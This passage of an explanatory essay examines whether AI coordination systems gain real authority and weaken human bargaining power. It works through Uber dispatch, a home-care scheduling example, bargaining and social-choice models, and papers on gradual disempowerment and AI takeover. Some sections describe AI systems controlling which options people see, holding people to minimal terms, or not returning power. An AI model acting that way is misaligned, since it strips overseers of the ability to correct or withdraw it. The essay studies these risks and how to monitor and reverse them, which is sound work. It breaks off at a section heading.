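# Do AI coordination systems gain authority and weaken human bargaining power over time?

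## What a coordination layer is, and how authority and bargaining power can be measured

Much paid work and trade now runs through software that brings people together, sets the terms between them and records what they did. People disagree about whether this software gradually takes over decisions that people used to make, and whether those who rely on it lose the ability to bargain. A single ride-hailing trip involves most of the disputed issues.

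When a rider requests a car in the Uber app, algorithms compare the available drivers, according to the company's privacy notice for drivers (Uber, 2026). They consider each driver's location, distance from the rider, traffic, the requested destination and past data, which in some markets includes whether the driver and rider have reported a bad experience with each other. The app sends the request to the selected drivers, and one of them accepts. Algorithms also calculate the rider's price and the driver's earnings. In some cities the driver earns a base fare plus a rate per minute and per mile. In others the app shows an upfront fare based on factors such as driving conditions and demand at that hour. After the trip, the driver and rider can rate each other from one to five. Uber generally keeps trip records for seven years and uses trip data to train the models that match later riders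 and drivers.

Uber states in its pricing principles that it does not use personal data to personalise prices for individual consumers. That statement covers riders, and drivers' pay is harder to check. In London the fare and the driver's pay have varied independently since early 2023, so the take rate (the share of the customer's payment that the platform keeps) changes from trip to trip. In their audit *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) found lower pay after the change. They also note that the driver's app does not show what the passenger paid and that Uber bars drivers from asking. Since December 2024 drivers have seen a weekly average take rate, without a breakdown by trip.

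Software of this kind is a coordination layer: a system through which many parties find each other, agree terms, divide work or settle disputes, and which they would find hard to bypass. A group chat in which nurses swap shifts doesn't qualify, because they could replace it in an afternoon. Leaving a ride-hailing app is harder, because a driver who leaves also loses access to its riders. The difficulty of bypassing a system is a matter of degree, and it can change even if the software doesn't.

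Dispatch is only one form of coordination layer. An online marketplace rarely tells anyone what to buy, but its rankings can leave a seller on the tenth page of results with almost no customers. An AI mediator, which researchers have tested in experiments, takes in the positions of parties who disagree and drafts terms they might all accept. Even without the power to impose those terms, it would have influence because it chooses which compromise the parties consider first.

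### Formal and real authority

Uber has the right to choose which driver receives a request, but with millions of users a day, no employee could examine each match. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. Real authority often lies with whoever has the information.

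The argument is that a superior who knows little about the options will approve a well-informed subordinate's proposal, provided that his aims are not too far from hers. She can always overrule him, but she would risk getting something worse. He therefore makes the decision in effect, even though she keeps the right to make it.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the superior learns what the available projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. If the superior is informed, she picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate is informed, his favourite goes through, which happens in a share (1 − E)e of cases. Suppose the manager of a taxi fleet understands one dispatch in five well enough to judge it, and the dispatch software has adequate data for nine in ten. The manager then decides 20 per cent of dispatches, and the software's proposal goes through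 in 72 per cent (0.8 × 0.9). In the remaining 8 per cent, neither has a basis for choosing. If the fleet grows and the manager can judge only one dispatch in twenty, the software's share rises to 85.5 per cent (0.95 × 0.9), even though the rules about who may decide have not changed.

In the model, the superior chooses how closely to look. She puts in effort until the extra cost of being informed equals the extra benefit, which is (1 − αe)B. Here B is the value to her of her best project, and α is the fraction of B that she can expect from the subordinate's favourite. With B at 100 and e at 0.9, being informed is worth 55 to her when α is 0.5 and only 28 when α is 0.8. It therefore makes sense for her to scrutinise a subordinate less when he is well informed and has roughly the right aims. Overload and urgency, which are both present in dispatch, also reduce scrutiny, because a superior with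 many subordinates has little attention for each and a decision that cannot wait leaves no time to investigate.

Aghion and Tirole's model describes people, and only part of it applies to software. Much of their paper concerns the incentive a subordinate has to work harder when he expects to get his way. This incentive doesn't apply to software, and if its proposals depart from what the superior wants, the cause is an error or the objective its designers gave it. The part of the model about information still applies, and it doesn't depend on the software having human traits. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, suggest that authority can attach to a machine's outputs through delegation and organisational rules even when the system doesn't understand its role, though they present this as a research question, not an established result.

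Real authority is hard to measure because rule books do not record it. Aghion and Tirole propose sending out questionnaires, checking whose interests the decisions serve, counting how often superiors overrule proposals, and finding out whom people in the organisation court. A low count of overrulings may mean that the proposals are good or that the reviewers have stopped reading them. Aghion and Tirole add that subordinates censor themselves and do not propose what they expect a superior to refuse. If engineers tuned a dispatch system until managers stopped complaining, the count would also be low, but the managers' wishes would still govern. Courting may be easier to observe in a marketplace, where sellers who used to take a buyer to lunch now rewrite their product titles to climb a ranking.

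Courts sometimes have to judge how much authority people have over automated decisions. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard Uber's defence that it kept a "human in the loop" by having staff review automated decisions about drivers. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, a case summary from the EU agency for living and working conditions, the court found on the facts that these reviews were only a symbolic act. If so, the reviewers had formal authority but very little real authority.

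### Bargaining power

Authority is about who decides, whereas bargaining power is about the terms each side can get. Bargaining power depends heavily on what would happen if the two sides failed to agree, and Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, made that dependence exact. Each party's disagreement point is what it gets if there is no deal. Nash set conditions for a reasonable agreement: no alternative should be better for both parties, two parties in identical positions should do equally well, and removing options they would not have chosen should leave the outcome unchanged. Only the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their disagreement points satisfies all the conditions. If the parties are dividing money, and each values every extra pound equally, however much it already has, each gets its disagreement point plus half of the total gain from agreeing.

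Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a deal between a worker and a platform is worth 100.

| Worker's disagreement point | Platform's disagreement point | Gain from agreeing | Worker gets | Platform gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | 30 | 45 | 55 |
| 10 | 40 | 50 | 35 | 65 |
| 10 | 60 | 30 | 25 | 75 |

In the first row, the two sides could have 70 between them without a deal, so agreeing adds 30 and each takes 15 of it. The product of their gains is 15 × 15 = 225, compared with 20 × 10 = 200 if they split the whole 50–50. Then the local taxi firm that would otherwise have hired the worker closes, and the worker's disagreement point drops to 10. Later, many new drivers sign up, so the platform can easily replace this one and its own disagreement point rises to 60. The worker does the same work throughout but ends with 25 instead of 45. In general, the worker receives half of (100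 + worker's point − platform's point), so each pound lost from the worker's alternative reduces their share of the deal by fifty pence.

Nash assumed bargainers who are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. London drivers who cannot see the fare are far from meeting these assumptions, and a driver given an upfront offer can only accept or decline it. The formula is therefore better for predicting which way terms will move than for predicting anyone's pay. It has some support as an account of haggling. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) analyses bargainers who take turns making offers, under pressure either from impatience or from the risk that talks break down. As that pressure becomes negligible, the outcome approaches Nash's solution.

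Deciding what counts as the disagreement point is a more serious difficulty. Economists often use whatever each party could earn elsewhere, which Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) call naive in *An outside option experiment*. Their strategic analysis predicts that an outside option affects the deal only if a bargainer would otherwise take it, and in their experiment this prediction performed well against the conventional one. In the first row, if neither side earns anything while talks continue, they would split the 100 equally, because 50 beats both the 30 and the 40 available elsewhere. Cutting the worker's alternative to 10 would change nothing. Raising the platform's to 60 would matter, because the platform would rather leave than accept 50, and the worker would have to settle for 40. Evidence that workers' alternatives have shrunk therefore shows that their terms have worsened only if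 there is also evidence that workers would otherwise have left, or that the platform believed they would.

Parties can also threaten to harm each other. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended the theory to include such threats. For example, workers can threaten to strike, and a platform can threaten to deactivate a driver's account.

Tracking bargaining power therefore requires knowing which alternatives each side would actually use, what losses each can impose on the other, and how the terms change when either of these does. The take rate alone can be misleading. If the deal in the last row grew from 100 to 140, the worker would get 45, the same amount as at the start, but the worker's share would have fallen from 45 to 32 per cent. The worker would be worse off by share but not by amount, and both are reasonable measures.

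### Three questions that come apart

Three questions about a coordination layer are easy to confuse, but the answer to one doesn't settle the others. They are whether the system decides more than it used to, whether the people it coordinates get worse terms, and whether those people can still change its goals or withdraw it.

How much a system decides, the terms people work on, and their power to change or stop the system can each change separately. If a taxi cooperative replaces its dispatcher with software, the system decides far more than before, but fares and shares can stay the same, and members can still vote to rewrite the software's objective or cancel its licence. Before dynamic pricing, Uber took a fixed percentage of each UK fare, which Binns and colleagues record rising from 20 to 25 per cent. The increase left drivers with less of any given fare, but it gave the software no new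 decisions to make and took no vote away from drivers. In a warehouse, the works council, which employees elect to represent them, might have a veto over scheduling software. If management negotiates that veto away, shifts and pay may stay the same at first, but employees can no longer stop the system.

Leverage has two parts, one over a system's goals and the other over its deployment. Drivers might persuade a platform to count unpaid waiting time when it matches trips but be unable to remove the software, while a city might be able to ban an app but have no influence on how it matches trips. One person's freedom to leave is not leverage over deployment, because the system keeps running without them. Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, go further and deny that most people have even that freedom: "The general public are not users of AI; they are subject to AI." They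 conclude that public distrust will not discipline companies through the market and that regulation must do so instead. Their description fits software that an employer or a benefits office imposes better than it fits an app that both drivers and riders chose to install, though a driver with a car loan may feel just as unable to leave.

The three may be connected over time. For example, people who lose their veto this year may get worse terms next year, but showing that losing the veto caused the worse terms would require separate evidence.

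### The system and its owner

Saying that an algorithm cut someone's pay doesn't establish who had the power to cut it. When the UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber's drivers were workers with employment rights, it noted that Uber sets the fare and that drivers may not charge more than the app calculates. It concluded that Uber dictates what drivers earn. On this reading, the company holds the power and exercises it through the app.

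In contrast, *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that law and policy should treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises, because these systems already screen job applicants, decide loans and coordinate logistics with minimal human involvement. This classification is functional and makes no claim about consciousness or personhood. But minimal human involvement in individual decisions is weak evidence that a system holds power of its own, because a bank that can change its lending model next week still controls its lending, however few loans its staff read.

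A better test is whether the owner could take the decisions back, and how much it would lose by doing so. Aghion and Tirole describe cases where a superior can recover delegated authority only at a cost, and so steps in only when leaving things alone would cost more. Suppose a firm would lose £1 million by returning to human dispatch, while its software's poor decisions cost it £600,000. The firm will keep the software running. As the cost of reversal rises, the owner tolerates more decisions it dislikes, and at some point it makes sense to say that authority has passed to the system, whatever the system was built to do. The London case shows no sign of this, since Uber was able to replace its own pricing rule there in 2023. Drivers may still have lost bargaining power under the new rule, but if so, they lost it to Uber rather than to the software.

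There are three main views of how AI coordination systems affect authority and bargaining power over time. The first is that a system gains authority as it gathers data and trust, so that people check it less, find it harder to leave and end up with little say over its aims. The second is that these systems strengthen people, because software that finds partners, compares offers and negotiates at low cost gives individuals alternatives and allies that once only large organisations could get. The third is that ownership and rules, rather than the technology itself, will determine who gains.

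## The case that these systems gain authority and people lose leverage

In the first view, AI coordination systems gain authority through a feedback loop. Using a system produces data that improves its results. Better results lead people to trust it and hand it more decisions, which produces more data. Meanwhile, the staff who used to make those decisions leave or fall out of practice, and organisations that refuse to delegate fall behind competitors that do. Each step can be sensible for the person who takes it, so the argument doesn't depend on the system's owner plotting or the AI seeking power.

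Each step also rests on an assumption, and these assumptions are easier to examine in a single organisation. Suppose a home-care agency employs four schedulers to decide which carer visits which patient, and then buys software that proposes each week's rota.

### From use to dependence

Each rota leaves a record of who arrived late, which visits overran and which patients complained. The argument depends on the software's supplier being able to keep these records and learn from them, as Uber does with its trip data, and on the rotas continuing to improve as records accumulate. But the supplier probably learns less from the ten-thousandth punctual visit than from the hundredth, so a rival with a tenth of the data may produce rotas that are nearly as good. And if the agency owned the records and could take them elsewhere, the data would improve its rotas without tying the agency to one supplier.

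Better rotas must then lead people to trust the system more. Aghion and Tirole's model gives a reason to expect this, because well-informed proposals are less worth checking. If the schedulers changed forty proposals a week in the first month and three a week by the end of the year, they would be right to spend less time checking, provided the rotas had really improved. People can also trust a system more than its results justify. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) analyses 1.5 million conversations with the company's Claude models for signs that AI undermines users' own judgement, and reports that the potential for this appears to be increasing. But a private conversation with a chatbot is very different from a scheduler checking a rota. Trust can also collapse. After one missed insulin visit, people might go back to checking every rota, which would stop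 the loop for as long as the checks lasted.

People who trust a system with one task will delegate more to it only if they treat its success at that task as evidence about others. Good rotas are weak evidence that the same software should set carers' pay or decide which patients can manage with fewer visits, but an agency that is pleased with its rotas may readily buy the next module. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) similarly predicts that as people come to trust AI agents, the agents will seem fit for more important functions with less human intervention. A few companies and a few models will probably dominate at first, so a handful of developers may in effect make decisions that millions of people used to make separately. If 500 agencies rent the same scheduling model, one change to how it weighs travel time alters the working day of carers at all of them. The paper points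 out that voters can remove a president who takes too many risks but have no similar check on a widely used model, and may be unable to find out why it acted as it did.

This is also the step where people most clearly have a choice. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), an earlier statement of the same worry, argues that ceding decisions to such systems would result from collective human choices and is not inevitable. For example, the agency can buy rota software without the pay module.

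Going back to manual scheduling requires someone who can still build a rota by hand. If the agency keeps one of its four schedulers, and she spends three years approving the AI's proposals, that skill may fade, along with unwritten knowledge such as which families will accept a late visit. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this kind of loss across a whole community. In the model, good decisions require both general knowledge shared by the community and knowledge of one's own situation. People add to the shared knowledge when they work things out for themselves, but accurate personal advice from an AI gives them less reason to do so. The shared knowledge then shrinks, and below a critical threshold it eventually disappears, even though the personal advice stays good. A summary by the MIT Stone Center describes a "sweet spot": moderately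 accurate AI can leave people better off on balance, but with very accurate AI the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the benefit. The model is theoretical, and it also shows that better pooling of what people learn makes collapse less likely. For the agency, pooling might mean having its schedulers write down what they know and build one rota a month themselves.

Competition makes it costly to stop at any of these points. If three schedulers cost £90,000 a year and the agency makes 100,000 visits, a rival that has dismissed its own schedulers can charge 90p less per visit. A council that awards contracts on price will choose the rival. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest* gives a similar example of an imaginary hammer manufacturer, where robots outpace the line workers and AI agents can run the business side. This step assumes that the saving is real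 and that customers don't value what the schedulers were protecting. A council could remove this competitive pressure by requiring every bidder to keep enough staff to run a week's visits without the software.

If the six steps were independent and each had an 80 per cent chance of holding, all six would hold only about a quarter of the time. Defenders can reply that the steps reinforce one another, since competition shortens the time available for checking and lost skills make checking harder. They can also argue that the system gains real authority well before the last step. By the time the schedulers change only three proposals a week, the software already settles most visits, even if the agency could still return to paper.

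Who benefits from that authority is a separate question. If the supplier but not the agency can change how the software weighs travel time against seeing the same carer each week, the supplier has leverage over the software's goals. The agency keeps leverage over whether the software is used for as long as it could realistically cancel the contract. The carers and patients may not have had either kind of leverage to begin with.

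### Institutions that stop needing people

The best-known version of this reasoning for whole societies is gradual disempowerment, the thesis that people could lose influence over society step by step, without any takeover, as AI replaces them in its institutions. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, summarises the central claim of the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and coauthors (2025) that states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human labour and thought. On this account, nobody had to design that alignment, and automation removes the reliance that produced it.

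Taxation is the clearest case. A government that relies on income tax needs its citizens to be healthy, educated and willing to work, so it has reason to listen when they object. If it relied mainly on taxes from AI companies' profits, it would lose less by ignoring them. Mohseni cites Ross's 2001 work on oil and democracy as a precedent, saying it found that states that depend little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them. Businesses that no longer need employees, and media that no longer need human writers, would be in a similar position. These losses of leverage could also reinforce each other. For example, companies that earn more from AI could spend some of that money on influencing the policies that determine how much they earn.

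Much of the argument depends on how far institutions look after people because they need their labour. Institutions also look after many people whose labour they don't need, including pensioners and people too ill to work. Laws and moral commitments may protect such people regardless of their economic use, in which case the protection would survive automation. Or workers and taxpayers, whom the state did need, may have won those protections for themselves and their families and defended them since. In that case, the protections would weaken after everyone's labour became dispensable. The evidence from oil states somewhat favours the second explanation, but even those states have always needed people to staff their armies, hospitals and courts.

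*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) extends the argument to governments in which people keep their votes but lack the expertise to contest what AI systems recommend, though its estimates of how many years this would take come from a simulation. The formal rules would not show this loss of leverage, because people would still have the right to vote.

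### Counting who can decide

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, have proposed a way to detect this shift. Their paper, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a choice by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive when any one member left. The paper suggests tracking over time how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

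In a hypothetical committee of five that decides by majority, any three members can carry a vote. The ten possible groups of three are the committee's minimal decisive coalitions. If AI systems take over seats one at a time, the number of these coalitions stays at ten, but their membership changes.

| Seats held by AI | Three humans | Two humans, one AI | One human, two AIs | Three AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
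| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

After the first replacement, people still hold four of the five seats, but the number of three-member majorities they can form on their own falls from ten to four, because each member belongs to six of the ten. With two AI seats, the three remaining people must all agree to carry a vote without AI support. With three AI seats, people can't carry a vote on their own at all. These changes don't necessarily make outcomes worse. If three AI members always voted as the people they replaced would have, every result would be the same, but people could no longer change a result by themselves.

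Moon and Boudreaux call this kind of replacement AI enfranchisement, one of three pathways in their model. In another, human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. If two of the five members leave and nobody replaces them, any two of the remaining three form a majority. Every minimal coalition is still fully human, so the composition measure would not change, but the coalitions shrink from three members to two and their number drops from ten to three.

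The remaining pathway is agenda control, where AI systems influence which options decision-makers see. Suppose the committee again has five members, and software reduces sixty possible visiting plans to a shortlist of three. All five members would have chosen a plan under which patients always see the same carer, but the software dropped it because it involved too much driving. They vote unanimously for the best plan on the list. All ten majorities still consist of humans and nobody has overruled the committee, yet it has missed the plan that every member wanted. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the model, Boudreaux calls this the most subtle of the three mechanisms, because people don't know about options they never see.

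Agenda control is probably the most important way coordination layers gain authority. Few of them have a vote, but marketplace rankings and AI mediators' drafts both influence which options people consider. Counting votes at the final stage would miss this influence. An auditor would have to treat the shortlist as a separate decision in which only the software is decisive, and then check how easily the committee could see the other fifty-seven plans. The software's control is weak if one click reveals them, and much stronger if the committee has ten minutes and no way to search.

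The model's end state is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices. A committee that requires unanimity also has just one minimal decisive coalition, made up of all its members, so the measure has to include who belongs to the coalition to identify who has lost out. Boudreaux has a coalition of AI systems in mind, and he gives three reasons why people might not recover their power. The AI systems would have to hand it back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from many connected decision processes would be expensive and complicated. Only the first reason follows from who holds the votes. The other two are predictions about skills and costs that a count of coalitions doesn't test.

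*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses two quantities to distinguish a weak position from a permanently weak one. The first is how much influence people have at a given time, from 0 to 1. The second is the probability that they avoid losing it for good. The home-care agency might score low on the first and high on the second if it lets software decide every rota this year but can cancel the contract in January. The paper's criterion is whether people can shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements, even if they don't supervise every action. It doesn't treat dependence or temporary delegation as enough to show permanent loss. Much of the accumulation argument establishes dependence, so its more alarming conclusions need a further reason why the arrangement can't be undone.

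Boudreaux suggests practical warning signs: how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision one system handles. Override rates are ambiguous, like any other count of overrulings. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes decisions and tests of whether an organisation could restore human decision-making. The tests would be more informative. An agency that ran its visits without the software for a week would learn directly whether it could still stop using it.

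### What people get when they are needed less

Counting coalitions concerns authority, while Mohseni's paper is about the terms people get. It examines the hope that humans and AI will remain good partners because each will need the other. He calls this mutualism, the biological term for a relationship between species that benefits both.

He first argues that a bargain guarantees each party only its disagreement point, which can be worse than what it had before the other party appeared. In the earlier example, the worker accepted 25 because only 10 was available elsewhere by then, although the local taxi firm had once offered 30. Both sides can peacefully accept an agreement that leaves one of them worse off than if they had never met.

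In the model, the human population and the AI population divide one unit of resources. People receive a share x and the AI receives the rest. The AI has a goal that uses up resources, and its "preferences" are only a summary of what AI systems reliably do, with no claim about inner states. Four quantities determine what people can get if the AI doesn't care about them:

- θ is the AI's independence, meaning the fraction of its full productivity that it keeps without human help. At 0 it depends on people completely, and at 1 it doesn't need them.
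- x_h is the share people need to be as well off as they were before AI.
- x̄ is the share that sustains the labour, institutions and infrastructure people contribute.
- γ is the cost people can impose on the AI if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most it could produce.

Leaving γ aside for now, suppose the AI would produce 100 units of its goal with all the resources and full human cooperation, and 100θ without people. If it gives people a share x that keeps them contributing, it produces 100(1 − x), so it gains from cooperation only when x < 1 − θ. People gain only when x > x_h, and they keep contributing only when x ≥ x̄. A share that benefits both sides therefore exists only if θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h).

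In Mohseni's model, AI can make resources more productive in human hands, which lowers x_h. In the version he uses for calculations, if resources become four times as productive, people need only a quarter of them to match their old position, so x_h is 0.25. If x̄ is 0.1, x_h is the larger of the two, and exchange fails once θ reaches 0.75.

| AI's independence (θ) | AI's output without people | Largest share it would give up | Shares that benefit both sides |
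|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20 | 0.80 | between 0.25 and 0.80 |
| 0.60 | 60 | 0.40 | between 0.25 and 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 75 | 0.25 | none |
| 0.90 | 90 | 0.10 | none |

The condition depends on how much the AI still needs people, not on how capable it is. An AI ten times as capable would produce 600 without people instead of 60, but it would also gain ten times as much from their help, so the largest share it would give up stays at 0.40. Mohseni therefore recommends monitoring AI's dependence on human labour, chips and power as well as its capability.

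People may not get a good deal even when one exists. As the AI's bargaining power increases, their payoff falls towards their disagreement point or the minimum that keeps them contributing, whichever is higher. On Mohseni's scale, life before AI is worth about 0.63 to people. With the numbers above, the share that keeps them contributing is worth about 0.33. If a breakdown would cost them half of what they had before AI, their disagreement point is 0.32, so an AI with enough bargaining power could hold them to roughly half their former level even while it depended on them completely. Mohseni also solved the model at 16,384 combinations of parameters. A mutually beneficial share existed at 62.3 per cent of them, but the two sides would agree on one at only 36.8 per cent if the AI did not care about people. He attributes the difference to bargaining power. These percentages depend on the parameter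 ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

People also have leverage from the harm they could do by refusing or resisting, which γ measures as a share of what the AI can produce. At θ = 0.8, the AI would give up at most 0.20 in exchange for help, which is less than the 0.25 people need. If people could also inflict a loss of 10 on an AI that can produce 100, γ would be 0.1 and the AI would concede up to 0.30 to avoid a breakdown. But if the AI's output grew to 1,000 and people could still inflict a loss of only 10, γ would fall to 0.01 and the AI would concede at most 0.21. Mohseni doesn't count a relationship as mutualism if it depends on this threat alone, because the AI would be better off without people.

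### Being needed as a group

The analysis so far has treated people as a single bargaining party. Mohseni's chokepoint result drops that assumption and is the part of the paper most directly relevant to today's platforms. If several identical groups can supply something the AI needs, each group gets only its disagreement payoff, however badly the AI needs it.

Suppose two groups of workers can each do a job worth 100. Each group had 40 before AI and would now have 20 without the job. If the first group asks for 60, the second can win the work by asking for 59, and the first then does better by asking for 58. The bidding ends at 20, because neither group gains by working for less than it would have anyway. If the second group had a slightly better alternative, worth 25, the price could rise no higher than 25, which is still well below 40. The buyer needs one of the groups but can replace either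 with the other, so nearly all the value goes to the buyer. If the groups bargained together instead of undercutting each other, they would control a chokepoint, an input that others need and cannot get from anyone else.

A ride-hailing company could not complete a trip without drivers, but it can do without any particular one. We can therefore infer little about drivers' earnings from the company's dependence on them unless they can act together. The same applies to proposals to keep control over AI through computer chips and data centres. Mohseni accepts that this would give someone leverage, but it would belong to whoever held the chips. In one of his computed examples, a group of 5 per cent controls the scarce input and stays above its pre-AI position until θ passes 0.92, even if the AI cares about nobody. Everyone else already relies on the AI's care at θ = 0.5. The gap comes from his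 assumptions that the majority bargains less effectively and would suffer more from a breakdown. When he gives the majority the small group's values for both, it needs no care from the AI at θ = 0.5.

Competition can also change which AI systems people deal with. In Mohseni's model, a system that leaves people some of the resources grows more slowly than one that keeps everything, unless someone penalises the second. Take a case where the first system leaves people 0.25 of the resources. If monitors catch the second system half the time and take 60 per cent of its resources, the expected penalty is 0.30 and that system dies out. If they catch it only 40 per cent of the time, the expected penalty falls to 0.24 and it spreads. Competition therefore works against restraint, as the last step of the accumulation argument claims, only when the penalty for keeping everything is too small. Customers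 who leave count as a penalty, along with fines and inspections.

Mohseni concludes that people should secure binding commitments while they can still say no. Suppose that today's terms give people 60 and the AI 40, and that further development would raise the total to 200 but leave people with only 50, because the AI would have a stronger position. A split of 70 and 130 would be better for both sides, but the AI, or its owner, can't credibly promise people 70 if nothing will bind it later, so people who can still halt development will do so. A works council that can veto scheduling software, for example, could trade its consent for a permanent right to revise the software's objective, but it would have nothing to offer if it had already given up its veto.

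Mohseni's model applies to a coordination layer only by analogy, because it concerns the human and AI populations as a whole, while a dispatch app is one company's software, used by a small part of humanity. The analogy also fits some parts of the model better than others. An app that relies on human drivers has a θ close to 0, so the exchange condition is easily met and gives no reason to expect bad terms. Unequal bargaining power and replaceable suppliers do give a reason to expect them, and both existed in labour markets long before AI. Driverless cars would raise θ and make the exchange condition harder to meet.

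Mohseni's model and Moon and Boudreaux's model both derive consequences from assumptions, without measuring anything. Mohseni says he assumes, but does not show, that as AI becomes more capable it will also become more independent, stronger in bargaining and harder to hurt, and that people will lose more if bargaining fails. The model's trend over time comes from these assumptions. If new tasks for people keep appearing, as he acknowledges they might, θ might never approach 1.

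### Three objections

Comparative advantage is the economists' usual reason for optimism. Mohseni takes the argument from the economics writer Noah Smith, who says that well-paid work could survive even if AI were better at every task, because the total amount of AI is limited. Suppose an hour of AI time produces 100 contracts or 50 rotas, and an hour of a person's time produces one contract or two rotas. The AI is far better at both, but it could write two contracts in the time it takes to make one rota. A person who spends an hour making two rotas therefore frees enough AI time for four more contracts. Both sides gain if the person receives more than the one contract they could have written in that hour, but fewer than four.

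Mohseni accepts this reasoning but disputes how much follows from it. Comparative advantage guarantees that people add something, so θ is below 1. But people stay as well off as before only if what they add is worth more than the share they need, and four contracts an hour may not cover food and rent if AI companies have bid up the price of land and energy. Smith allows for an exception of this kind, in which computing can be made from energy and starving people to build more AI is profitable. The person also gets close to four contracts only if few others can make rotas. If thousands can, the price falls towards one. Competition among AI systems for human help raises people's share, but in the model it can't raise it above 1 − θ.

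Abundance suggests a different way out. If AI makes the economy enormous, people could live well on a tiny fraction of it, and leaving them that fraction would take almost nothing from the AI. Mohseni agrees that growth makes people easy to satisfy but says that this gives an indifferent AI no reason to satisfy them. Once θ is 1 and people can't penalize the AI, anything they keep still reduces what is available for its goal. Their protection then depends on alignment, which he represents as a weight from 0 to 1 on people's payoff relative to the AI's own goal. With capability at 100, human productivity at 4 and all the bargaining power on the AI's side, the weight must be about 0.99 to protect them. If human productivity also rises to 100, the required weight falls to about 0.73, and it stays there if both keep growing together. The exact figures depend on the units for the two payoffs,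 but the drop shows that abundance helps in the model.

The disagreement is then about whether the AI's goals are insatiable, meaning that its use for extra resources grows without limit compared with people's. Mohseni calls this a premise and says it could be false. He also concedes that if an AI could fully achieve its goals without taking anything from people, their position would be unchanged. For coordination layers, whether the premise holds depends partly on who owns them. A dispatch cooperative that aims to cover its costs has a goal it can satisfy, while a company whose shareholders always prefer more profit is closer to insatiable.

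The remaining objection is that AI is a tool, with no goals for anyone to bargain against. Mohseni replies that the second party in the model is then whoever controls the AI, and alignment means how much that party cares about everyone else. This reading fits today's coordination layers better, as Uber's control over fares illustrates. Even if the accumulation argument is right that decisions gather in one piece of software, what drivers or sellers get depends on the aims of the company that can rewrite that software and on what the law allows.

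Mohseni argues that law protects the weaker side by penalizing the stronger side for breaking its word, which is another form of γ. The protection lasts only while the penalties are large relative to what the stronger side can gain. If laws still bound an AI after people had lost all other leverage, he argues, that would be because another AI enforced them or because the constraint was built into the AI, and people would then depend on the enforcer's alignment. The argument is much weaker for present-day platforms, because human judges and regulators enforce the laws that bind them. The UK Supreme Court ruled that Uber's drivers had employment rights, and its power to do so didn't depend on anything the drivers could withhold from the company.

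## The case that AI coordination gives people more leverage

In the bidding example, two groups of workers undercut each other until the job paid only 20, even though the buyer needed at least one of them. The second view of AI coordination systems is that scattered people often end up in this position because organising is too hard, and that AI could make it much easier.

### Bargains that cost too much

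The argument goes back to *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) and the idea of transaction costs, meaning what it takes to find the people a decision affects, agree terms with them and enforce the result. Medema (2020) states the Coase theorem in its modern form, which holds that if people are rational and transaction costs are zero, resources go to an efficient use regardless of who first held the rights.

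Suppose a factory would gain £400,000 from emitting more, and the extra pollution would cost each of 10,000 nearby residents £60, or £600,000 in total. If the residents have a right to clean air, the factory can't afford to buy them out, so emissions don't rise. If the factory has a right to pollute, the residents could each pay it £50, or £500,000 in total, not to increase emissions, and both sides would be better off than if it did. Emissions are the same in both cases, but in the second each resident is £50 poorer.

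Now suppose it costs £50 to find, consult and collect money from each resident. Organising everyone would cost £500,000, which is more than the £200,000 a deal would create. So the residents don't organise, and each loses £60. The factory negotiates as a single party and has no such cost. If software cut the cost to £1 per resident, organising would take £10,000 and leave £190,000 to share.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, argue that AI agents could do much of the work of learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance at very low marginal cost. Someone who buys a home once a decade faces professionals who trade every day, and an agent that draws on millions of transactions would narrow that gap in experience. Agents can also hold many negotiations at once and keep them going for months, which helps people who would otherwise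 settle early for lack of time. In another of their examples, a job applicant wants to know about maternity leave but worries about what the question would suggest to the employer. If both sides commit their agents in advance to asking every legally permitted question, this one reveals nothing about the applicant.

In Nash's terms, easier search can raise a person's disagreement point. In the last row of the worker and platform table, the worker got 25 because their alternative was worth 10 and the platform's was worth 60. An AI delegate, an agent that searches or negotiates for one person or organisation, might find the worker an alternative worth 20. The worker would then get 30, if that alternative affected the bargaining. But if the platform's own agents found replacement workers faster and raised its alternative to 70, the worker would get 25 again. Delegates therefore improve people's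 terms only if they raise the value of people's alternatives by more than the other side's alternatives rise.

### Advocates and instant coalitions

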